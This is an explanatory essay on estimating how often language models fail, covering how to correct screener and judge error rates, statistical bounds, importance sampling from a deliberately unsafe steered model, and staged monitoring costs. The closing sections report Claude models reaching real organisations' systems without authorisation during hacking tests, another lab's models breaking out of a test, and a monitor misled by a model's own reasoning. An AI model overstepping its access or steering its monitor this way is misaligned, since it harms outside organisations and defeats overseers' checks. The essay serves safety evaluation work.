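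The responses a grader refuses to judge are likely to include many failures. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the main grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and called 167 of them harmful. Software that treats anything other than a flag as a pass would have recorded those 167 as harmless. A developer should record refusals separately, report how many there were, and give the responses to another grader or a person.

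### When people disagree

All these error rates treat the human label as correct. If people are themselves wrong some of the time, even a perfect screener will appear to make mistakes. Suppose two labellers each give the right label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, with only two labels to choose from. They will agree with each other on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of outputs. A perfect screener will agree with either of them on 90%, and one that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on about 82%, just as they do with each other. Agreement of 82% could therefore mean that the screener is as good as a person.

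A developer should compare the screener's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other. For the responses that two FAR.AI labellers read, kappa between the labellers was 0.80. Kappa between the screener and the labellers was about 0.71, calculated from the first-round counts, before disputes were reviewed. The screener therefore agreed with a labeller somewhat less than a second labeller did, though the comparison is approximate because only 120 responses had two human labels. One person can also label the same response differently at different times. When the labeller in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study relabelled 124 responses after an interval, 115 of the labels stayed the same.

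Some disagreements are slips that a second reading can correct, as when a tired reader overlooks one dangerous sentence in a long answer. Others are differences of judgement that rereading does not resolve, such as how much chemical detail makes an answer dangerous. Majority voting produces a label in those cases, but a different group of people might have voted the other way.

One way to avoid the problem is to remove the disputed cases. Zhao and colleagues used five language models to label their test set and kept an example only if at least four of them agreed. This probably removed the examples most likely to divide people, so a screener may well look more accurate on this set than on real outputs. They then had ten people label each example in a sample of the set, and on average the people agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. That average could mean that about eight people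 in ten agreed on every example, or that nearly everyone agreed on most examples and nearly everyone rejected the label on a few. In the second case, the models' labels on those few are probably wrong.

For a release test, the developer has to decide its policy on the disputed cases and write it into the instructions. Accuracy then means agreement with that policy as trained people apply it, so someone who rejects the policy can fairly reject the accuracy figure too. Where the policy is unclear, the developer can report a range. Suppose two people agree that 40 outputs are abnormal and disagree about another 10. The screener flags 34 of the 40 and 5 of the 10. Recall is 34 ÷ 40 = 85% if the disputed outputs count as normal and 39 ÷ 50 = 78% if they count as abnormal.

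## From flags to a failure rate

The easiest number to report after screening is the share of outputs the screener flagged. That share includes false alarms and omits missed failures, so it equals the failure rate only when the two are equal in number.

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a judge and three people labeled the same 375 responses to jailbreak attempts. By majority vote, the people called 240 responses unsafe. The judge flagged 221 of those 240 and 12 of the other 135, for a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 8.9%. Suppose the same judge screened 100,000 outputs, of which only 39 were abnormal.

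| | Jailbreak test | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 375 | 100,000 |
| Abnormal outputs | 240 | 39 |
| Abnormal outputs flagged | 221 | 36 |
| Normal outputs flagged | 12 | about 8,900 |
| Share flagged | 62.1% | 8.9% |
| Failure rate | 64.0% | 0.039% |
| Precision | 94.8% | 0.4% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but in the second, the share of outputs it flags is about 230 times the failure rate. For half of those flags to be right, it could raise only about 36 false alarms in 99,961 normal outputs. That is a false positive rate of 0.036%, about 1/250 of its rate in the test.

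The second column probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. All 135 normal responses in the test were answers to attacks, and a judge is less likely to raise a false alarm over an ordinary response such as a cake recipe. But even a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 500 false alarms, compared with 36 real failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a judge's raw score is too high and when it is too low. Applied to flags, their result is that the flagged share is correct only if the failure rate equals

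false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + share of failures missed).

For the judge that Rashid and colleagues used, this rate is 8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 7.9), or about 53%. At any lower failure rate, the judge flags a larger share of outputs than actually fail. A model close to release should fail far less than 53% of the time, so its flagged share will be too high unless the screener raises almost no false alarms.

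### Correcting the flagged share

If a developer knows the screener's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the failure rate. Call the failure rate *θ*, the flagged share *p*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Flags come either from abnormal outputs that the screener caught or from normal ones that it wrongly flagged, so

*p* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*θ*.

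Solving for *θ* gives (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*). Statisticians usually write this with the specificity *s*, the share of normal outputs that the screener leaves unflagged, which is 1 − *f*:

*θ* = (*p* + *s* − 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Suppose a screener with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of outputs. The corrected failure rate is

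(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.3%.

If the same screener flags only 1.5%, the formula gives −0.6%. A failure rate can't be negative, so one of the inputs must be inaccurate. With a specificity of 98%, the screener should flag about 2% of the outputs even if the model never fails. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, chance could easily reduce the expected 20 false alarms to 15, but in a batch of 100,000 it could not explain the gap, so the true false positive rate on these outputs must be below 2%. Perhaps the labelled sample contained harder text.

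Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero, which makes sense for the end of an interval. But a developer who reported a result of −0.6% only as "0%" would mislead readers. The negative result means only that any failures are too few to distinguish from this screener's false alarms.

The correction also needs a screener that is better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If a screener flags normal outputs as often as abnormal ones, *r* − *f* is zero and the formula is undefined. If the difference is only 0.1, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by ten.

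Even a good screener can give a very uncertain estimate, because the developer has to measure *r* and *s* on a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of screened outputs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of normal and abnormal outputs that people labelled to check the screener. Suppose the developer ran the screener on 100,000 outputs and measured its error rates on 500 normal outputs and 100 abnormal ones. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 1.3% plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 3%.

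Screening a million outputs would hardly narrow that range, because about 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Labelling 5,000 normal outputs would cut the margin to about half a point, though it is natural to want reviewers to spend their time on the failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten outputs of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

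Sometimes the developer would do better to ignore the screener and count failures in the human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues compared these options with the same number of labels. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both normal and abnormal outputs gives a more precise estimate only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a failure rate of 1%, the judge would have to be right slightly more than 99% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test set.

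### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference needs no separate estimates of recall and specificity. People label a random sample of the screened outputs, and the developer measures how far the screener's labels are off on average. If an abnormal label or a flag counts as 1 and anything else as 0,

failure rate = flagged share of all outputs + average of (human label − screener's label) in the sample.

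Suppose a screener flags 3,000 of 100,000 outputs and people label a random 2,000. The screener flagged 66 of the 2,000, and people find that 22 of those flags are right and 44 are false alarms. They also find five failures that the screener missed. Human minus screener is −1 for each false alarm, +1 for each miss and 0 for everything else, so the average is

(5 − 44) ÷ 2,000 = −1.95%.

The estimated failure rate is 3% − 1.95% = 1.05%.

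The human labels alone give 27 ÷ 2,000 = 1.35%. The estimates differ because the screener flagged 3.3% of the sample but 3% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more failures than average. But the adjustment is too large because only a third of the flags were right. The 95% margin is about 0.7 points with the adjustment and 0.5 points without it, so using the screener made the estimate less precise.

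A later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts by only part of the difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

failure rate = human-labelled share + *λ* × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the screener. In this example, the variance is lowest when *λ* is about 0.33, which gives an estimate of 1.25% with a margin of about 0.43 points. Without the screener, the developer would have had to label roughly 700 more outputs to get a similar margin. If the screener had raised three false alarms in the sample instead of 44, the 2,000 labels would have given about the same precision as 7,000 labels without it.

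The Rogan-Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference need different kinds of labelled sample. Rogan-Gladen works even if the labelled set contains a much larger share of failures than the test does, as long as the screener's error rates are the same in both. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, it stayed accurate when those shares differed, while the basic form of prediction-powered inference did not. Prediction-powered inference does not assume constant error rates, but its labels must come from a random sample of the outputs being measured.

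*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier labels. A reviewer who finds a failure about drug doses and then labels 50 more answers about drug doses breaks that assumption. The extra labels may help fix the model, but the developer should leave them out of the estimate or use a method designed for such sampling.

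### False improvements

Suppose an old model and a new one both fail in 1% of their answers, and the screener catches 80% of the failures of each. The screener tends to flag long answers, and the old model's answers are longer, so the screener's false positive rate is 3% for the old model and 1% for the new one. It therefore flags 3.8% of the old model's answers and 1.8% of the new model's. The failure rate appears to have halved, but only the length of the answers has changed. Screening more answers would make this false result look more certain.

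Correcting the new model's score with error rates measured on the old model makes the estimate worse. The formula would subtract a 3% false positive rate from a 1.8% flagged share and give a failure rate of −1.6%.

Fiedler found a real case of this when he compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the difference that each method estimated from the labels of one judge, Mistral Large. A positive number means that Gemma's estimated accuracy was higher.

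| Method | Estimated difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers but considerably better on Qwen's. Gemma was the better model, but the raw labels and the shared correction both put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded any advantage for Gemma. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large. The judge was unusually bad at these exam questions, so a safety screener may well do better. Still, the developer could not have told from the raw labels that the ranking was backwards.

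The warning came from human labels for both models. Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's recall plus specificity on each model before using the same correction for both. If the sums clearly differ, the developer should not share the correction. But a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's recall plus specificity did not clearly differ between them, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

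He also recommends that published results state whether they use raw or corrected labels, how many human-labelled answers there were and which models produced them. The confidence interval should cover the uncertainty in the human check as well as in the test. Lee and colleagues show why in a simulation with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones. Intervals based only on the judge's raw labels almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

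### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *θ*, the chance that *n* independent outputs contain no failure is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *θ*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *θ* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 outputs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 200,000, the developer would need about 600,000 outputs without a failure.

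Published bounds may use a confidence level stricter than 95%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a million maths problems generated from templates. Where a model made no mistakes, the paper reports an upper limit of 5.3 errors in a million, instead of the 3 in a million that 95% confidence would give. The higher figure matches a 99.5% limit, since −ln(0.005) is about 5.3.

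The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. Suppose people read every flagged output and find only false alarms, but the screener's recall is 80%. The limit then rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × *n*), or 3.75 ÷ *n*. If nobody has measured recall on this kind of failure, the developer can't calculate a limit.

The same calculation applies to the screener's false positive rate. To show that it is below the 0.036% needed in the earlier example, a developer would need about 8,300 normal outputs with no false alarms, whereas Rashid and colleagues had 135 normal outputs.

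An upper limit is also a poor basis for comparing two models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a version of the open model Qwen3-8B to compare passwords and similar secrets without leaking information through timing. A sample of 2,000 outputs from either the original or the retrained model usually contained no failure. It took a few hundred thousand outputs in total to establish that the training had made failures rarer.

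### Repeated answers to one prompt

All of this assumes independent outputs, and multiple answers to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A developer picks 100 prompts at random and draws 100 answers to each. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the 100 prompts include none that fail, in which case all 10,000 answers are fine. Applying the rule to 10,000 outputs would then put the failure rate below 0.03%, when it is really 1%. The safe choice for *n* is the number of prompts, which gives a limit of 3%.

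Repeated answers are still useful for finding failures that depend on chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 openly harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most probable token at every step. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of repeated answers even with the randomness setting at zero.

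Repeating a prompt reveals little about how a model responds to other wordings of it. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. One rewording raised the chance to 28%.

To get a valid interval from several answers per prompt, the developer can resample whole prompts. A program draws prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each prompt together, and calculates the failure rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method on comments about 82 scientific papers, resampling whole papers 10,000 times. It also varied the judge's recall and specificity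 each time, so that the interval covered uncertainty about both the sample and the judge's accuracy. The method doesn't work if the test contains no failures, because every resample then gives a rate of zero.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer can sometimes predict failures that a test was too small to reveal. Jones and colleagues' method uses elicitation probabilities, the chance that a given prompt produces a bad answer. These probabilities may all be tiny in a test of 1,000 prompts, but the largest follow a pattern that the developer can extend to larger numbers of prompts.

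Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The exponent would then be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have found no failure, but the method forecasts that 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

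In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates a score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow such a line approximately, whatever the rest of the data look like.

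The forecasts were tested on 100,000 model-written prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. Each forecast used a small group of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger group. When 900 prompts were used to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that overestimates can waste auditors' effort, while underestimates can hide real failures. A method that errs on the high side is therefore usually safer for a release decision.

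The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of many answers would be harmful. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average factor of about 20, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. An error of a factor of 20 still leaves the developer unsure whether to expect one harmful answer a week or several a day.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating answers. A real answer can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 prompts 100 or 500 times and searched the answers for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 or less, but this test needed at least a million answers.

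The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as the developer used in the test. Attackers who study the new model and change their approach will break that assumption. A line based on ten prompts can also shift a good deal if one of them happens to be unusually risky. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A forecast for billions of prompts extends the line much further, and nobody can check it before release.

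### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive, so Angell and colleagues draw them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then correct for the fact that the real model would rarely have written those answers. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version writes answer *x* and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model does, the estimated chance of a harmful answer is

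(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *k* is the number of answers and *h* is 1 if the judge calls an answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version writes 1,000 answers, the judge calls 500 harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate is

(1 ÷ 1,000) × 500 × (1 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. A thousand answers from the real model would most likely have contained no failure.

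To make the unsafe version, the researchers take the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and add it to the model's activations while it writes. If they add too much of it, the unsafe version writes answers that the real model never would, and the estimate becomes unreliable. To prevent this, they blend in the real model's probabilities or let the real model take over after the first few tokens, and they use a trial run to choose the best settings.

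On the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 answers from the unsafe version generally gave the same estimate as 10,000 from the real model. Across all the tests, the method reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It also worked in tests for flattery and false statements, which used 20 leading questions each. All the models were small, and each conversation had only one turn.

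Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities that forecasting needs. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the largest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so many in the second group were probably rewordings of requests in the first. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

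The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers do not. It can also miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version seldom produces. Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with longer code, which can go wrong in several ways. Their own method reverses the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities, measures failures where they are common, and extends the trend back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the real model instead of an unsafe version and direct more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

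Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's answers, including false alarms. In the example above, the unsafe version refuses about half the time and the real model nearly always, so the average refusal has a weight of about two. Wrongly flagging one refusal adds 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. The developer should have people read the flagged answers with the largest weights, since a single false alarm there can add 20 times the rate being measured.

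## Dividing the work between cheap screeners, model judges and people

Developers need some human labels to estimate a failure rate, but human reading is by far the most expensive kind of screening, so they try to reserve it for the outputs that need it. A cheap screener checks every output, a stronger model judge checks those the screener flags, and people read those the judge also flags.

### The price of a million judgements

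Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. @IT's *なぜ「Claude Code」で想定外のコストになるのか？*, a Japanese report on cost advice from Anthropic, explains that a model processes the text it reads in one phase but has to run once for every token it writes. A token the model writes therefore costs about five times as much as one it reads, and any reasoning before the verdict is billed as written tokens.

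Puresource News reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5, a large Anthropic model, cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Suppose a judge reads a rubric of 1,000 tokens and a conversation of another 1,000, then writes a verdict of 100. Each judgement costs

2,000 × $0.00001 + 100 × $0.00005 = $0.025,

so a million judgements cost $25,000. If the judge also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the bill would rise to $75,000. The developer can save money by putting the rubric at the start of every request. The provider can then store its processed form, and @IT puts the price of reading stored text at a tenth of the normal rate. That would cut the $25,000 to about $16,000.

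Small models are much cheaper. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI agents, estimates that GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, costs $0.0003 to judge one step of an agent's work, or $300 for a million steps. The conversations in the example may be longer than those steps, but even at three times the price, a million judgements would cost $900.

If a person earns $20 an hour and spends five minutes on a flag, each review costs about $1.67, or 67 times as much as one by the large judge. The judge also works faster, because many copies can run at once. At three seconds per judgement, 200 copies would finish a million judgements in a little over four hours.

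### Screening in stages

Kramár and colleagues trace the staged design to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 built a fast program for finding objects in pictures. Its first layer used little computation and rejected most parts of a picture that did not contain the object, so the layers that used more computation only had to examine the rest.

Suppose a candidate model produces one million outputs, of which 500 are abnormal. A screener with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 475 abnormal outputs and 19,990 normal ones. A model judge then reviews the flagged outputs. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on these outputs, it keeps about 428 abnormal outputs and 1,000 normal ones.

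| Stage | Outputs read | Abnormal among them | Outputs flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screener | 1,000,000 | 500 | 20,465 | $300 |
| Large judge | 20,465 | 475 | about 1,430 | $510 |
| People, at five minutes each | about 1,430 | about 428 | | $2,380 |

The whole process costs about $3,200 and takes people about 119 hours. It misses about 72 abnormal outputs, 25 at the cheap screener and 47 or 48 at the judge.

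Without the cheap screener, the judge would cost $25,000 and catch 450 abnormal outputs, but it would also flag about 50,000 normal ones. People would need 4,200 hours to read everything it flagged, which would cost another $84,000. Most of the saving from the staged design comes from having fewer false alarms, since people read a normal output only if both the screener and the judge flag it.

Human review accounts for about three quarters of the staged cost, so a better judge can save more than a cheaper screener. Halving the judge's false positive rate would give people 500 fewer flags to review and save about $830, so the developer could pay twice as much for the judge and still spend less overall.

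Developers can tolerate a fairly high rate of false alarms from the cheap screener. Anthropic makes this point about the classifiers on its live service, where a flag from the small classifier sends an exchange to a larger one instead of triggering a refusal. In the example, the developer might lower the screener's threshold so that recall rose to 99% and the false positive rate to 10%. The process would then miss about 55 abnormal outputs instead of 72, but people would have about 4,000 more flags to read. Including the judge's extra work, the change would cost about $8,700, or nearly $500 for each additional failure caught. That seems a low price for catching instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but a high one for catching a repeated phrase.

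### When an extra stage pays for itself

A cheap stage saves money only if it settles enough cases. Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap stage per output, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *a* the share of outputs that the cheap stage settles without passing them on. The two stages together cost *c*₁ + (1 − *a*)*c*₂ per output, which is less than *c*₂ only if

*a* > *c*₁ ÷ *c*₂.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives this rule for systems that send a question to a cheap model before an expensive one. In the screening example, the cheap screener costs about 1% as much as the expensive model and settles 98% of outputs, so it easily pays for itself.

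The cost ratio can be much less favourable. In one of Anthropic's systems, Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier that cost about a third as much to run as the larger one behind it, so it had to handle more than a third of exchanges without the larger one to save any money. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, which implies that it passed on roughly one exchange in ten. The whole system therefore cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on every exchange.

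Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run, so they can save money even if they settle fewer cases. In *StepShield*, simple text rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps, which would reduce the cost of judging a million steps from $300 to about $77. The share passed to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%. This makes the cost fairly easy to predict, even for a developer who doesn't yet know how often the model fails.

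Screening with three or more stages can cost far less than using the strongest stage alone, even if one of the stages is useless. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example with stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 units per item. The cheapest stage settles no items and the second settles 99% of them, so the average cost is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 units, compared with 100 for the strongest stage alone. Removing the cheapest stage would lower the average to 3.

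The share of outputs that a stage settles can change with each candidate model, so the developer should recheck it before assuming that the old arrangement still saves money.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

The figure of 72 lost outputs holds only if the screener and judge err independently. Their errors often overlap, because both may have been trained on similar labels and an output that is hard for one to classify is often hard for the other.

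Putting a screener before the judge adds surprisingly little to the number of known failures lost. The screener misses 25 of the 500, and the judge would miss 50 if it read them all. Together they would lose 50 if the judge's misses included all of the screener's, and 75 if the two sets did not overlap.

Mistakes shared by the screener and the judge have a much larger effect on the work left for people. Many of the 20,000 normal outputs that the screener wrongly flags will be answers to questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and these can mislead a judge too. If the judge wrongly flagged 30% of them instead of 5%, people would receive about 6,400 flags instead of 1,430, and would need about 535 hours to read them. The developer should therefore measure the judge's error rates on outputs that the screener has flagged, because using a false positive rate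 measured on ordinary text would greatly underestimate the plan's cost.

The judge is also a poor check on the screener if the two tend to miss the same failures. The candidate model's own text can cause them to miss a failure. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a monitor it was testing would have missed a serious incident because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring.

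People are a better check because they can notice things that neither the screener nor the model judge was built to detect. Anthropic uses its models to grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations and adds human review to check accuracy. Kramár and colleagues cite 2023 work by Greenblatt and others that combined a weak but trusted model, a stronger untrusted model, and expensive human oversight. The combination did much better than any one alone.

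### Auditing what nobody flagged

In the example, people never see about 998,600 of the million outputs. To look for missed failures, the developer might have people read a random sample of 3,000 of these. If all 3,000 are normal, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the unseen outputs is abnormal. There could still be about 1,000 missed failures, twice as many as the test actually contains.

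We can infer very little about recall from this result. People confirmed 428 failures among the flagged outputs. If the process had missed another 1,000, it would have caught only 30% of all failures. Its true recall is about 86%, but because there are only 72 failures among the unseen outputs, a sample of 3,000 of them would contain no failures about four times in five.

Reading more outputs lowers the upper limit on missed failures, but slowly. To bring it down to 100, people would have to read 30,000 outputs and find no failures. Even at one minute each, that would take 500 hours, more than four times as long as reading all the flagged outputs.

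The developer can learn more by separately auditing the outputs that the judge cleared. The judge cleared about 19,000 outputs that the screener had flagged, and about one in 400 of these is abnormal. A random sample of 3,000 from this group would contain about seven abnormal outputs, enough for a rough estimate of how many the judge missed. Only about one in 39,000 of the 979,500 outputs that the screener never flagged is abnormal, so a sample of 3,000 from that group would probably contain none.

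Having the judge audit the unflagged outputs does not solve the problem either. Auditing a random 100,000 of them would cost $2,500, but the sample would contain only two or three failures. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary outputs, people would have to read about 5,000 false alarms to find those failures. Lowering the screener's threshold is often a better use of the money, because the extra flags come from outputs that scored just below the old threshold rather than from a random sample.

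### Self-assessment

Another way to cut costs is to have the model screen its own conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one such system, called self-assessment, which Anthropic made public in October 2026. Right after Claude writes a response, the system prompts it to assess whether the conversation involves harmful activity. Claude writes a short report, hidden from the user, that can include the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority, and whether Claude refused the request.

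This is cheap because the server can reuse the stored result of Claude's earlier processing of the conversation. Suppose the conversation has 10,000 tokens, the question about safety has 200 and the report has 60. At Fable 5's prices, a separate copy of the model starting from scratch would cost about 10.5 cents. Reusing the stored conversation at a tenth of the reading price cuts this to 1.5 cents. Anthropic's own costs probably differ from its prices, but the proportional saving should be similar. Anthropic tested a similar idea in 2025, when it added a classification prompt to the model itself as a comparison for cheaper classifiers.

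On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations the share was 94%, and Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they are not strictly recall. If the classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, self-assessment would catch between 70% and 80% of all harmful conversations, depending on how many it found among those the classifier missed. If some of the classifier's flags were wrong, some of the flagged conversations that self-assessment passed may have been harmless.

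At the reported rates, self-assessment as a first stage would pass fewer conversations to the next stage than the screener in the example, but it would miss more failures. With 500 harmful conversations in a million, it would catch 390 and miss 110, compared with 25 missed by the screener. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations, half as many as the screener did.

The system has been running on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026, and Anthropic measured it on deployed use, not in pre-release tests. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity when someone deliberately tries to get around the model's safeguards, and red-teamers try much harder to do this than most users. A jailbreak that worked when Claude wrote its answer is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it, so it could affect the assessment too. The published figures cover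 only harmful activity, not dishonesty or malfunction.

On live traffic, the system only marks conversations for later review, so a wrong flag takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. Using it to compare two candidate models in a release test would risk false improvements like those described earlier, because each model would be screening itself.

### Transcripts that nobody had screened

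All of these calculations assume that the cheap screener reads every output. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests where the screener had not done so. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored test runs, six of which involved this access.

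The tests measured how well the models could hack into simulated targets. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a setup mistake gave some of them access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests had noticed. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test. By July 24, Anthropic had found all three incidents, using evidence that had been stored for up to three months. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

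To save time in the July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for runs in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search missed some. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. However good a screener is, it can't catch failures in transcripts it never receives. If it catches 90% of the failures in the transcripts it reads, but those transcripts contain only half of all failures, its overall recall is 45%.

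Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, and Claude then read those. At 2.5 cents per transcript, reading the flagged ones would cost $230,000, compared with $12 million for all of them. The true costs were probably much higher, since a single test run can last many hours.

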